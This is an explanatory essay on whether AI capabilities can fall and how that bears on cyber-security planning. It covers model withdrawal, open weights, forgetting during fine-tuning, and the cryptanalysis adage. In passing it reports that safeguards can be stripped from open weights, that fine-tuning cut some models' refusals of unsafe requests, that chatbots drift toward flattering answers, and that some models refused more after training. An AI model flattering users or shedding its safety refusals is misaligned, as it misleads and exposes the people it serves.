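# Can AI Capability Decline, and Should Capability Trends Drive Security Planning?

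## What it means for an AI capability to decline

An AI capability is a kind of task that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can perform, together with how well the system performs it. Examples include translating a contract and finding a security flaw in a computer program. Governments, companies and security agencies closely watch capabilities like the second because people can misuse them. When planning, they often assume that once some AI system can do a harmful thing, AI will always be able to do it, and later systems will do it better. The popular version of this assumption is that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use.

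Whether an AI capability can decline matters because defences take time to build. Suppose a health service needs four years to replace the old software in its hospitals, and its advisers expect criminals with AI to be able to break into that software in two. Those four years are the lead time, the time between deciding on a defence and having it in place, and because of it the service must commit the money before anyone has seen the attack. If the ability arrives and stays, each month the service delays leaves the hospitals exposed for another month. If the ability may arrive and then fade, say because AI companies withdraw the models that have it, a cheaper stopgap might be enough.

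The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk adopting measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for firm evidence leave people unprotected. In a joint statement of June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, favoured acting quickly. They warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". They also urged organisations to use AI for their own defence, which means that a fall in capability would leave defenders worse off if they lost a model they relied on.

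### The parts of an AI system

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model called Lantern that reads software code and finds security flaws in it. Lantern is dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves good and harmful ends. A developer can use Lantern's list of flaws to repair a program, and an intruder can use the list to break in.

The model consists of weights, a very large set of stored numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers in two main stages. In pre-training, the company runs an enormous quantity of text and code through the model, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, the company refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, or by training it on examples of requests it should refuse. Post-training can add a skill and can also change how readily the model uses one it already has.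 After training, the weights stay the same until someone alters them.

Customers use a model's weights only as part of a product, which also includes a harness, a website, content filters and a price list. The harness (many engineers say "scaffold") is the software that gives the model its instructions, a memory, and tools such as a window for running a suspicious program. A company can change almost everything about a product in an afternoon without changing the weights, so a complaint that "the model got worse" leaves it unclear whether the weights or something else changed.

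A company's control over a model depends on whether it publishes the weights. If it keeps them on its own computers and sells access, it can restrict the service or switch it off. Once it publishes them as open weights, anyone can download them, copy them and run them in private. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall open weights and that users can strip out the safeguards more easily.

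Testers compare Lantern with its rivals using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark might contain two hundred programs with known flaws, and the score might be the share of those flaws that a model finds.

### Five things that can fall

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A great deal hangs on the conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving skills from one model to another, spells them out in a formula. A model $M$ has a capability if

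$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

The formula describes a test that puts questions $q$ of the relevant kind to the model in a range of wordings $p$, scores the answers with a measure $m$, and averages the scores. The model has the capability if the average stays well above a baseline $\tau$, even when the wording changes slightly. The questions, wordings, measure and baseline can all change while the model stays the same. If Lantern's score drops from 60% to 50% because testers swapped in harder programs, Lantern has not declined.

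The averaging is also a choice, and arguably the wrong one for security, because a determined attacker will try many wordings and keep whichever works. A model's **latent capability** is what it could do with the best prompting, tools and effort, whether or not it normally does so. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as latent if prompting, or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity, can draw it out, and as absent if the model would need more training to acquire it. A model's **expressed performance** is what it does in ordinary use or in one particular test.

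Psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs only because of how the question is worded. Models fail for similar reasons, such as an awkward prompt format or a limit on answer length. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it were to "try", and concludes that a failure does not necessarily show that the capability is missing.

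*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) further divides capability into what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how well it follows instructions. Lantern's score could fall because of a decline in any of the three. It might no longer be able to detect a certain flaw, it might detect the flaw when pressed but give a two-line answer by default, or it might report the flaw correctly in a format the harness can't read, so that the test records a failure. Only the first is a loss of latent capability, and a benchmark score alone may not distinguish it from the other two.

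A test result mostly sets a lower limit on what a model can do. Success under fair conditions is good evidence that the model has an ability, but a worse score is much weaker evidence that it has lost the ability. A common exception is a benchmark whose answers have leaked into the training data. A model can score above its real ability by reproducing those answers, and its score will then drop on a fresh benchmark even though the model has not changed.

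Latent capability and expressed performance can fall separately. Suppose the company retrains Lantern on modern programming languages, and the model unintentionally loses the ability to find flaws in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still run. Researchers call this kind of loss "forgetting" and use "unlearning" for training that removes an ability on purpose. Lantern's latent capability has dropped, but if customers rarely ask about COBOL, its performance in ordinary use stays the same. And if a rival sells a model that finds COBOL flaws just as well as Lantern did, attackers still have access to that ability.

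Suppose instead that the company leaves the weights alone and, to save money, halves the computing time that Lantern spends on each answer. Many recent models work through a problem in intermediate steps, and their performance depends partly on how much computing they get while running. Customers see worse results the same day. Anyone who pays for the longer setting gets the old results back, so the latent capability has not changed.

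**Available capability** is the most capable system that a given actor can actually obtain and run. It makes no sense to state it without saying whose it is, since an intelligence service and a teenager with a laptop face very different limits. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a way to think about how it changes for those who train their own models. They write the performance that an investment of $i$ dollars in computing can buy at time $t$ as a function $f^{t}(i)$, and assume that

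$$f^{t+1}(i) > f^{t}(i)$$

because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Two effects follow. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance each year (the performance effect). This is a useful model of how abilities spread, but the inequality is an assumption, so the model cannot serve as evidence that available capability never falls. It also keeps the budget fixed. An actor who loses funding, or a supply of chips, can slide backwards while the technology advances.

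An attacker who rents access can lose capability even more easily. Suppose a criminal group uses Lantern through an ordinary paid account. The company starts checking customers' identities and closes the account, and its competitors then adopt the same checks. The group falls back on a weaker open-weight model it had already downloaded. Its available capability has dropped, but no lower than the best open model it can run. Lantern is as good as before, and honest customers notice no difference. The group may still be able to do about as much damage if its usual victims run software so old that the weaker model is enough to attack it.

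The **frontier** is the highest capability of any existing system, or of any public one where the text says so. Because it is a maximum, most declines don't affect it. If Lantern lost half its skill but a rival's model was already better, the frontier would not change. It falls only when the leading system is lost and nothing equally good remains. For example, if a laboratory had an unreleased model far better than any other at finding flaws and deleted every copy, the frontier would drop to the next best system. Lantern's customers and the criminal group would be unaffected, since neither had the deleted model. Outsiders might not learn of the fall. Bengio and colleagues observe that the public and policymakers can see very little of the systems that AI companies use only internally.

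Finally, **net capability** is what an attacker using AI can achieve against the defences in place at the time. Suppose software makers start running Lantern on their programs before release and fix what it finds. An intruder using Lantern can then achieve less, even though the model, its ordinary performance, the intruder's access and the frontier are all unchanged. Pilz and colleagues say leading developers could help by using their stronger models to find weaknesses before others exploit them with weaker models. They doubt that this works in every field, and suggest that attackers in biotechnology may keep a large advantage even against defenders with better AI. Net capability can also rise without any change in AI. For example, an organisation becomes easier to attack over time if it keeps using a program after its maker stops issuing fixes.

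A related measure, uplift, is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as an ordinary internet search. Uplift can shrink because people do worse with AI or because they do better without it. If novices find 20 flaws a day with Lantern and 5 with free tools, the uplift is 15. If the free tools improve until novices find 15 flaws a day with them, the uplift falls to 5, but nobody is safer.

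### Three claims about the trend

People who say that AI "only gets better" may be making any of three claims, and each could be true of one of the five quantities and false of another.

| Claim | What would refute it | What a planner could infer if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The level never falls | Any drop below a level already reached | Keep a defence in place once the threat has appeared |
| The level keeps rising | A lasting plateau | Expect today's defence to need strengthening |
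| The level rises at a steady rate | A lasting slowdown or speed-up | Put a date on when the defence must be ready |

Of the claims that capability never falls, that an ability stays once it exists, and that capability grows steadily, the first, which mathematicians would call monotonicity, is the weakest. Even a flat line satisfies it. Steady growth implies the other two for as long as it lasts, but they do not imply steady growth, and arguments tend to go wrong by assuming that they do. Proof that nobody can recall a downloaded model would support the claim that an ability stays, for those who hold a copy, but it would give no reason to expect a better model next year. A chart of rapid past growth may be a fair guide to the next year or two and still provide little evidence about whether a government or a company could take an ability away.

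For AI, a "steady rate" usually means exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles in equal stretches of time. The length of that stretch is the doubling time. A level $C_0$ today becomes, after a time $t$ with a doubling time $d$,

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Forecasters most often put a model's time horizon into this formula. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, commonly half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

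The steady-rate claim needs the strongest evidence because a two-month error in the doubling time can leave a planner preparing for an adversary with very different capabilities. In the hospital example, if the time horizon is one hour today, again an invented figure, a doubling time of six months would bring it to 256 hours, or about six working weeks, after the four years it takes to replace the software. A doubling time of four months would bring it to 4,096 hours, or roughly two working years.

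The formula also cannot be used to predict when the growth will end. An S-shaped curve climbs and then levels off, but its early part looks just like an exponential. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its own data. With only the early part to fit, tiny differences in the measurements produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

Official forecasters acknowledge that they are unsure how fast AI capability will grow. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development: a plateau near present levels, slower progress, steady progress and sharp acceleration. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Both sets treat continued growth at the present rate as one possibility among several, and neither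 includes a decline in capability. Both also describe AI capability in general, which is closest to frontier capability, so a planner concerned with a particular attacker would still have to ask what that attacker can obtain and what it would achieve against the defences of the time.

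## Arguments that capability cannot fall

The simplest argument that AI capability cannot fall is that nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Developers keep adding new models, and a bad one does no damage because anyone who dislikes it can go back to an older one. So newer systems may overtake the best system available, but the best available system should never get worse.

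### The frontier as a maximum

A little notation shows exactly what this argument needs. Let $A(t)$ be the set of AI systems available to the public at time $t$, and let $c(i)$ be the capability of system $i$, measured as a score on some test. The public frontier is the best score in the set:

$$F(t) = \max_{i \in A(t)} c(i)$$

If no system ever leaves $A(t)$, next year's set contains everything in this year's set and perhaps some additions. Adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum, so if no $c(i)$ changes either, $F(t+1) \ge F(t)$. This proof uses no facts about AI, and it applies to AI only if systems never leave $A(t)$ and each $c(i)$ stays fixed.

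These assumptions can fail in several ways. Systems drop out of $A(t)$ when a company withdraws a model, or when people who hold the weights lose the hardware or money to run them. If $c$ measures success against real software and not against a frozen test, $c(i)$ falls when the targets change so that a model can no longer break into a program it used to. Losing know-how, for instance when the engineers who could rebuild a lost model have moved on, can shrink $A(t)$ or lower $c(i)$, and it also slows recovery.

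Suppose Lantern, the imaginary model that finds flaws in software, scores 80 on a fixed test, and the best open-weight model scores 60. The company then withdraws Lantern.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | Public frontier | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| February (the company withdraws Lantern) | none | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| September (a better open model appears) | none | 70 | 70 | 70 |
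| December (a rival launches a closed model) | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

The public frontier drops by 20 points in February, so monotonicity doesn't hold for it. But it can't drop below 60 while people keep copies of the open model and computers to run it on. This floor only rises in this example, and it may be the more useful number for planning against misuse.

How far the frontier can drop depends on how far open models lag behind it. If they stay a steady number of months behind, capability can fall only to roughly where the frontier stood that many months ago. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading laboratories. On that estimate, withdrawing every closed model would set attackers back by only months. The setback could last longer if the developers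 of open models had been learning from the closed ones.

The frontier also falls less when a model is withdrawn if other closed models are nearly as good. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable in capability, and a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. However, a reader's comment under the essay quotes a newsletter whose author thought that GPT-5.5, with a similar harness and budget, would have fallen well short of what Mythos achieved. Still, an interviewee named Kramer, in a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT, expected the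 next OpenAI and Google models to follow Mythos, with open Chinese models a few months behind them.

Less obviously, a system can also leave the set for financial reasons. The essay on Mythos describes the model as very expensive to run and expresses doubt that Anthropic had the resources for a general release. The essay on nationalisation argues that frontier models "depreciate within months", which leaves their owners little time to recover the cost of training, and that it is unclear whether selling access will ever be sustainably profitable. A model that depreciates this way still works as well as before, but a newer model undercuts its price. Its owner may therefore switch it off even if no one has decided that it is dangerous.

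The capability floor is much cheaper to maintain. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, an essay on falling AI prices, gives the example of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026. It runs on one consumer graphics card that sells secondhand for about $2,000. In Alibaba's own tests, it matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks. Alibaba chose those benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence that the two models are equal in general. The price of the card better supports the claim that an attacker who loses access to paid services can still run a useful model at home.

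### Ideas that nobody can take back

Even if every copy of a model disappeared, people would still know that such a model was possible and roughly how to build one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general version of this argument, writing that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which people are good at doing, but they have no way to put the balls back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial and some have been mixed blessings, but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

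Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to ban nuclear physics, but someone would leak the secret or scientists abroad would discover it. Governments might also confiscate all the glass, but fragments would remain for a long time. Even if civilisation collapsed and people forgot the method, they would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear research.

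The possibility of rediscovery is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a dangerous idea will simply be forgotten. It doesn't show that the capability never falls, because the idea may stay forgotten for a long time before someone rediscovers it. Bostrom allows for such gaps when he says that a period of vulnerability can end because people find an affordable protection, or because technological regress makes the dangerous act infeasible again.

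The urn also holds ideas, which people may lack the means to carry out. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that nuclear weapons may be a counterexample to the claim that harmful abilities always spread. AI weights are closer to a finished device than to an idea, because anyone who downloads them has the model itself. Running the model still takes chips and electricity, and the largest models need a great deal of both. Bostrom thinks that restricting materials and equipment works well against some dangerous technologies, but not against those whose ingredients are already everywhere. Because consumer graphics cards are nearly everywhere but data centres are not, hardware restrictions are more likely to work against the largest models than against small ones.

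*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) goes further than his later urn metaphor. It proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease. Bostrom reasons that research priorities affect only the order of discovery. If everyone neglects a technology today, general progress in instruments and understanding will one day make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

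Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never get round to developing a technology that they could have developed. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop, in which case its condition would not be met.

Even if the conjecture is true and research continues, it doesn't follow that capability never falls. The conjecture is that people will *obtain* each capability, not that they will keep it. A civilisation that gained an ability, lost it for fifty years and then regained it would still satisfy the conjecture. The conjecture also gives no dates, so it is of little help to a health service with four years to replace its software.

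The historical evidence for the conjecture is that useful information has tended to accumulate across generations. Bostrom considers this pattern unmistakable, though he grants that some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods. He observes that a long stretch of steady growth is compatible with a cyclical history, in which decay follows each period of growth. He rejects the cyclical view of history as a whole, but his observation applies with some force to modern AI, whose record covers only a few years of growth.

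Someone can believe that nobody can un-invent a technology and still think delay is useful. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he calls differential technological development. He argues that even if every harmful technology is bound to arrive, it helps if the protection arrives first or soon after. A withdrawal that takes the frontier from 80 back to 60 for seven months, as in the table, could be very useful to someone halfway through building a defence.

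### The codebreakers' saying

In computer security, people more often quote a saying about cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes: "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse." The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, reports that people inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) use this saying. He had quoted versions of it earlier on his blog, Schneier on Security. *New Attack on AES* (2011) says he had heard that it came from the agency, and *Another New AES Attack* (2009) calls it the cryptographer's adage. The saying's origin is therefore hearsay, but that matters little if the saying is true.

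The 2009 post gives the example of AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers often practise attacks on versions with fewer rounds than the real one. In 2000, Schneier and six colleagues described an attack on a nine-round version of AES-256 that needed about $2^{224}$ steps, far more than any computer could perform. Later work reduced this to $2^{120}$ steps, and the attack reported in 2009 needed $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion, which a computer can perform easily.

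The saying holds up well because codebreaking nearly meets both conditions in the frontier formula. The set $A(t)$ is the set of known attacks, and nobody can withdraw a method that is already in print. Each attack's effectiveness stays constant because the cipher it targets is a fixed piece of mathematics. An attacker uses whichever known method takes the least work, so a new method that takes more makes no difference.

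Codebreaking can appear to get worse when researchers withdraw a published claim. A reader commenting on the 2011 Schneier on Security post pointed out that researchers had withdrawn their claim of an attack on SHA-1 that took around $2^{52}$ steps. SHA-1 is a standard way of computing a short fingerprint of a file. A later estimate put the number of steps between $2^{65}$ and $2^{69}$, at least eight thousand times higher. No real ability had disappeared, since the faster attack had never worked as described. A trend in AI scores can likewise go down when someone finds a mistake in a test.

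An attack can also get better, as the saying holds, and still be impractical. The 2011 post was about the first attack to recover a key of the full AES-128 faster than trying every key. It needed $2^{126.1}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$, making it less than four times faster, and the researchers who found it wrote that it did not threaten the practical use of AES. In 2013 Schneier expected the NSA to have techniques that academics did not know about, but he doubted that they would break modern ciphers of this type in practice. He estimated that a breakthrough would have to take at least 48 bits off the effective length of a 128-bit key to matter. He also noted that defenders could respond to many advances by using longer keys, which changes the target.

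Changing the target is much more common in ordinary software. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. The essay on Mythos in Schneier on Security says these vulnerabilities "will never again be available to attackers". But it also warns that many systems cannot receive patches, many owners don't install them, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing it. It predicts a more dangerous period in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term.

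The strength of the case for monotonicity depends on what $c$ measures. A model that stays available keeps its score on a frozen set of tasks almost by definition. But if $c$ measures what an attacker can do to systems that people are using and repairing, it can fall every time a patch is released. The codebreakers' saying supports monotonicity only for frozen tasks, while people who apply it to AI need monotonicity to hold for attacks on maintained systems to reach their conclusion.

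### "The worst AI you will ever use"

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI in business, did much to popularise the idea outside security. Stanford Seed (2024), a programme for entrepreneurs at Stanford's business school, lists his four rules for working with AI, and the last is "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." He offers this as a working assumption because the technology is young and developers are still building a lot of it. He also worries about startups that design their products around current models' weaknesses.

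This seems like good advice for a startup, and it has held up. But his reasons for expecting capability to grow leave open whether existing models will stay available. A business can accept losing an old model if its replacement is better, but a security planner has to ask whether an attacker will be able to use that replacement.

The best-known reply to the slogan is a Prospect magazine column, *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025), which UMass Amherst (2025) credits to Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches public policy and communication there. Zuckerman argues that web search is worse than it was a decade ago even though its algorithms and servers have improved. Marketers learned to manipulate the rankings and filled the web with pages designed to sell things, faster than the search companies could respond. He calls search a "technosocial system" because its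 quality depends on how people behave around it as well as on the technology.

He expects similar trouble for chatbots. Companies tune them on feedback from users, who tend to prefer flattering answers to correct ones. Owners may also make a model worse on purpose. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user asked it to name the biggest threat to western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected, and by the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates.

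Rufus Rock makes a more commercial version of the argument in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, claiming that the product may get worse even as the technology improves. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) He asked ChatGPT for a candle that smelled of pine forest and old bookshop and got five good suggestions, a task he thinks hopeless on Amazon. He doubts that this will last, because AI companies lose money and will come under pressure to sell advertising. In his and his colleagues' research on Amazon, the most-clicked sponsored results were often 17% more expensive than the ordinary ones and a third less relevant. He also expects sellers to plant fake reviews where chatbots will read them.

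Much of this is persuasive about consumer products but has little bearing on misuse. Advertising in shopping results does not make a model worse at writing malicious code. Musk could change Grok overnight because his company controlled it, but no company can do the same to a copy that someone has downloaded. Zuckerman and Rock mostly show that $c(i)$ can fall for closed products, which does not lower the floor.

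Price is a partial exception. AI-RDN's *why ai feels worse even as it gets better*, an article on a British academic site, complains of constant prompts to upgrade to a $249 plan for Google's Gemini. It argues that access to chatbots' raw capability is shrinking, although the capability itself may not be. This would reduce what a poorly funded criminal can obtain, but a well-funded one would pay for access.

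The comparison with search does contain one point that matters for security. Search got worse because marketers kept adapting to defeat it. When an intruder uses AI to attack a company, the defenders are the ones trying to defeat it. If they adapt as energetically as the marketers did, AI could improve every year while intruders achieve less with it. Zuckerman's argument therefore supports a possible fall in net capability, which is what defenders care about most, but it gives no reason to expect that fall unless defenders adapt.

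Prospect also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested in 2025 that progress might be levelling off. A plateau would be consistent with monotonicity, because capability would not fall. Progress also had not levelled off by May 2026, when the essay on Mythos described AIs as much better at writing software than they had been six months before.

A broader objection is that nothing about AI is inevitable, because people choose what to build and use. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits traces claims of inevitability to technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working on it. He notes that the companies making these claims profit if others believe them. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a fixed part of life for about fifteen years. Then evidence emerged that phones harmed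 teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the United States began to ban them.

The example shows that a society can change how it uses a technology, but it doesn't show a loss of capability, since the phones work as well as ever and pupils can use them again after school. Enforcing a ban like this also requires seeing who breaks it, which is hard when people run downloaded models in private. Eisikovits has a stronger case about models that don't exist yet. Nobody has to train next year's frontier model, and the countries able to do so could in principle agree on limits. He makes a similar point about military AI, where he finds the argument for keeping up with rivals compelling but thinks it draws attention away from arms control. Monotonicity is a claim about existing systems, so someone could accept it in full and still think the next increase is a choice.

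### Smooth growth is a different assumption

Security plans at AI companies often depend on another premise, approximate continuity, which is easy to confuse with monotonicity. It holds that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with the computing power, research effort and data put into AI development, without large sudden jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) lists it as one of five assumptions behind a Google DeepMind group's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI.

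The assumption matters to Shah and colleagues because it justifies extrapolation. If growth is smooth, a developer can look a few steps ahead, build defences against what is likely to come next and correct mistakes along the way. If capability could jump at any moment from chatbots to systems that outperform everyone at everything, the developer would have to prepare for arbitrarily powerful AI immediately. Shah and colleagues can tolerate surprises that are rare, confined to narrow skills and too small to take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success.

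They support the assumption partly with the history of technology, in which very large jumps are uncommon, and partly with measurements. They cite an analysis by Owen that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when training used ten times as much computing. This is good evidence against very large jumps, but a 20-point error is uncomfortably large for someone watching for a model to cross a danger threshold. Individual tasks are less predictable. GPT-3, for example, improved dramatically on a set of arithmetic word problems, though its training computing also increased more than tenfold. Jumps of that size are rare in the literature they searched.

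Continuity and monotonicity are independent. A frontier that went 20, 20, 90 would never have fallen, but the jump to 90 would violate continuity if inputs had grown only gradually. If laboratories cut their spending a little each year and replaced their old models with slightly weaker ones, so that the frontier went 80, 78, 76, capability would fall every year while following inputs smoothly, as continuity requires. The withdrawal of Lantern, which took the frontier from 80 to 60 in a month, is not evidence against continuity, because the company switched off a service without changing the relation between inputs and capability.

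Capability can be monotonic and still leap suddenly next month, so a planner who relies on monotonicity alone may be unprepared. A planner who relies only on continuity may wrongly assume that today's best model will still be on sale.

Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to inputs, and explicitly not to calendar time, so predicting when a capability will arrive also requires predicting how fast the inputs will grow. They argue that computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency could plausibly keep growing at close to their historical rates until about 2030. They also think it plausible that AI will start to automate AI research, which would increase research effort and speed up progress. The doubling time of some measured capability could then shrink from six months to two months without violating continuity.

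They identify another complication that affects both the floor and the frontier. Someone outside the laboratories might discover a better prompting method or harness for a model, giving many users abilities that no safety test had covered. The $c(i)$ of an old model would then rise with no change to its weights. The open model that scored 60 in January might score 68 by December on the same secondhand graphics card.

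## Experiments in which training removes a capability

Training can lower a model's latent capability because it changes the weights, whereas withdrawing a model or filling its product with advertising leaves them unchanged. Sometimes training lowers capability by accident, when a model loses an old skill while its developers teach it a new one. Developers also do it on purpose, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by trying to remove an ability from a finished model. Experiments of both kinds have produced models that can do less than they otherwise would, but the losses vary widely in size and in how easily they can be reversed.

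### How new training overwrites old skills

A model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training repeatedly runs an example through the model, measures the error in the answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This procedure doesn't check how the model would now answer questions from its earlier training.

A toy model shows what can go wrong. It has two weights and answers a question consisting of two numbers by computing

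$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The model has already learned that the answer to (1, 1) is 2, with both weights equal to 1. Its developers then train it on one new question, (1, 0), whose answer should be 3. The model outputs 1, so training raises $w_1$ to 3. Training doesn't change $w_2$, because that weight is multiplied by zero and so didn't affect the output. The model now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

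Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly. Training that alternated between the two questions would find these weights, but training on the new question alone does not. The same thing can happen in theory with real classifiers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that forgetting can occur even when one model could have handled all the tasks at once, so forgetting doesn't mean that a model lacks the capacity for them.

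For a skill that a model has learned well, the damage from further training is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i\, \delta_i^2$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the model's error on the old task, $\delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ moves, and $h_i$ is how sensitive the old task is to that weight. The formula ignores interactions between weights. Large movements are harmless if the old skill barely depends on the weights that move. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, uses this by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

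The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, and then the 17 that involve adding two. After one round of practice on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Children learn sums in much the same order without forgetting the earlier ones. Researchers now usually call the effect catastrophic forgetting.

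### Seven models after legal and medical training

Thede and colleagues tested how far this still happens in large modern models. They took seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 billion to 80 billion weights and trained them further on general material mixed with legal or medical material. One method was instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written answers to requests, here 60,000 of them. The other was direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely, here with 126,000 examples.

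They then compared each model with its original on CapTrack, their collection of 28 existing benchmarks. The benchmarks follow the division described earlier between what a model can do, what it does by default and how well it follows instructions. All results are percentages of the original score, so a 10% loss takes a score of 60 down to 54.

The results for the largest Qwen model show why the separation is useful. After legal training, its scores rose by 0.4% for factual knowledge and 0.7% for following instructions. A developer who checked only those scores would have missed a 16.4% fall in multilingual robustness, which measures how well the model's abilities hold up across languages. Its answers also became 4.3% less wordy, which many customers might not consider a loss.

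Other models lost more after instruction fine-tuning on legal data. Multilingual robustness fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama family. Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of worse results in mathematics and programming, while Qwen stayed stable. The drop in programming matters for security because finding security flaws depends on programming skill. These results are good evidence that ordinary post-training can reduce latent capability, at least in models of this size.

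The largest changes were in default behaviour. When Thede and colleagues gave the models tasks that lacked necessary information, Gemma's compliance fell by 54.9% after instruction fine-tuning, because the models increasingly refused to answer. Someone running an ordinary benchmark could easily mistake these refusals for a lost ability. Further training can also weaken refusals that developers want to keep. After preference optimisation, Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often, which makes a model more useful to an attacker even if it has learned nothing new.

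Under matched conditions, preference optimisation lowered performance by 2.71% on average, compared with 12.66% for instruction fine-tuning. It also restored some of the ability lost in instruction fine-tuning. The Llama family's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and a measure of how completely the models answered went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. Such a quick recovery suggests that the ability was still in the weights, though the second round of training could also have retaught some of it.

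Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites one that attributed the decline mainly to worse instruction-following. In another, fine-tuning skewed the model's inference about which task it had been given but left the underlying ability intact. After legal training, the imaginary Lantern might still be able to find the flaws in a program but summarise its licence agreement instead.

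Researchers disagree about whether bigger models forget more. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, but another study found that forgetting got worse as models grew, with a drop of about 10% on a standard knowledge test. A third found that some models degraded sharply while others barely changed, depending on their design and pre-training. These findings don't justify assuming that scale alone will solve the problem or make it worse.

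To prevent the losses, Thede and colleagues tried blending the new weights with the original ones and, separately, limiting how freely training could change the model. Both methods reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less law. Replacing the legal examples with general ones gave mixed results.

Replay, which means mixing old training data in with the new, seems to work better. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pre-training data greatly reduced forgetting and allowed fast training without the usual damage. Thede and colleagues' general examples may have helped less because they were requests and answers rather than pre-training text. A company that trains its own models has the pre-training data, but a law firm adapting someone else's model usually does not. *Forgetting in Language Models* notes that such a firm might instead use text generated by the model,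 which can approximate the data it learned from.

### Copied answers and the model's own answers

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction fine-tuning, instead trains the model to imitate supplied answers. In several comparisons, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

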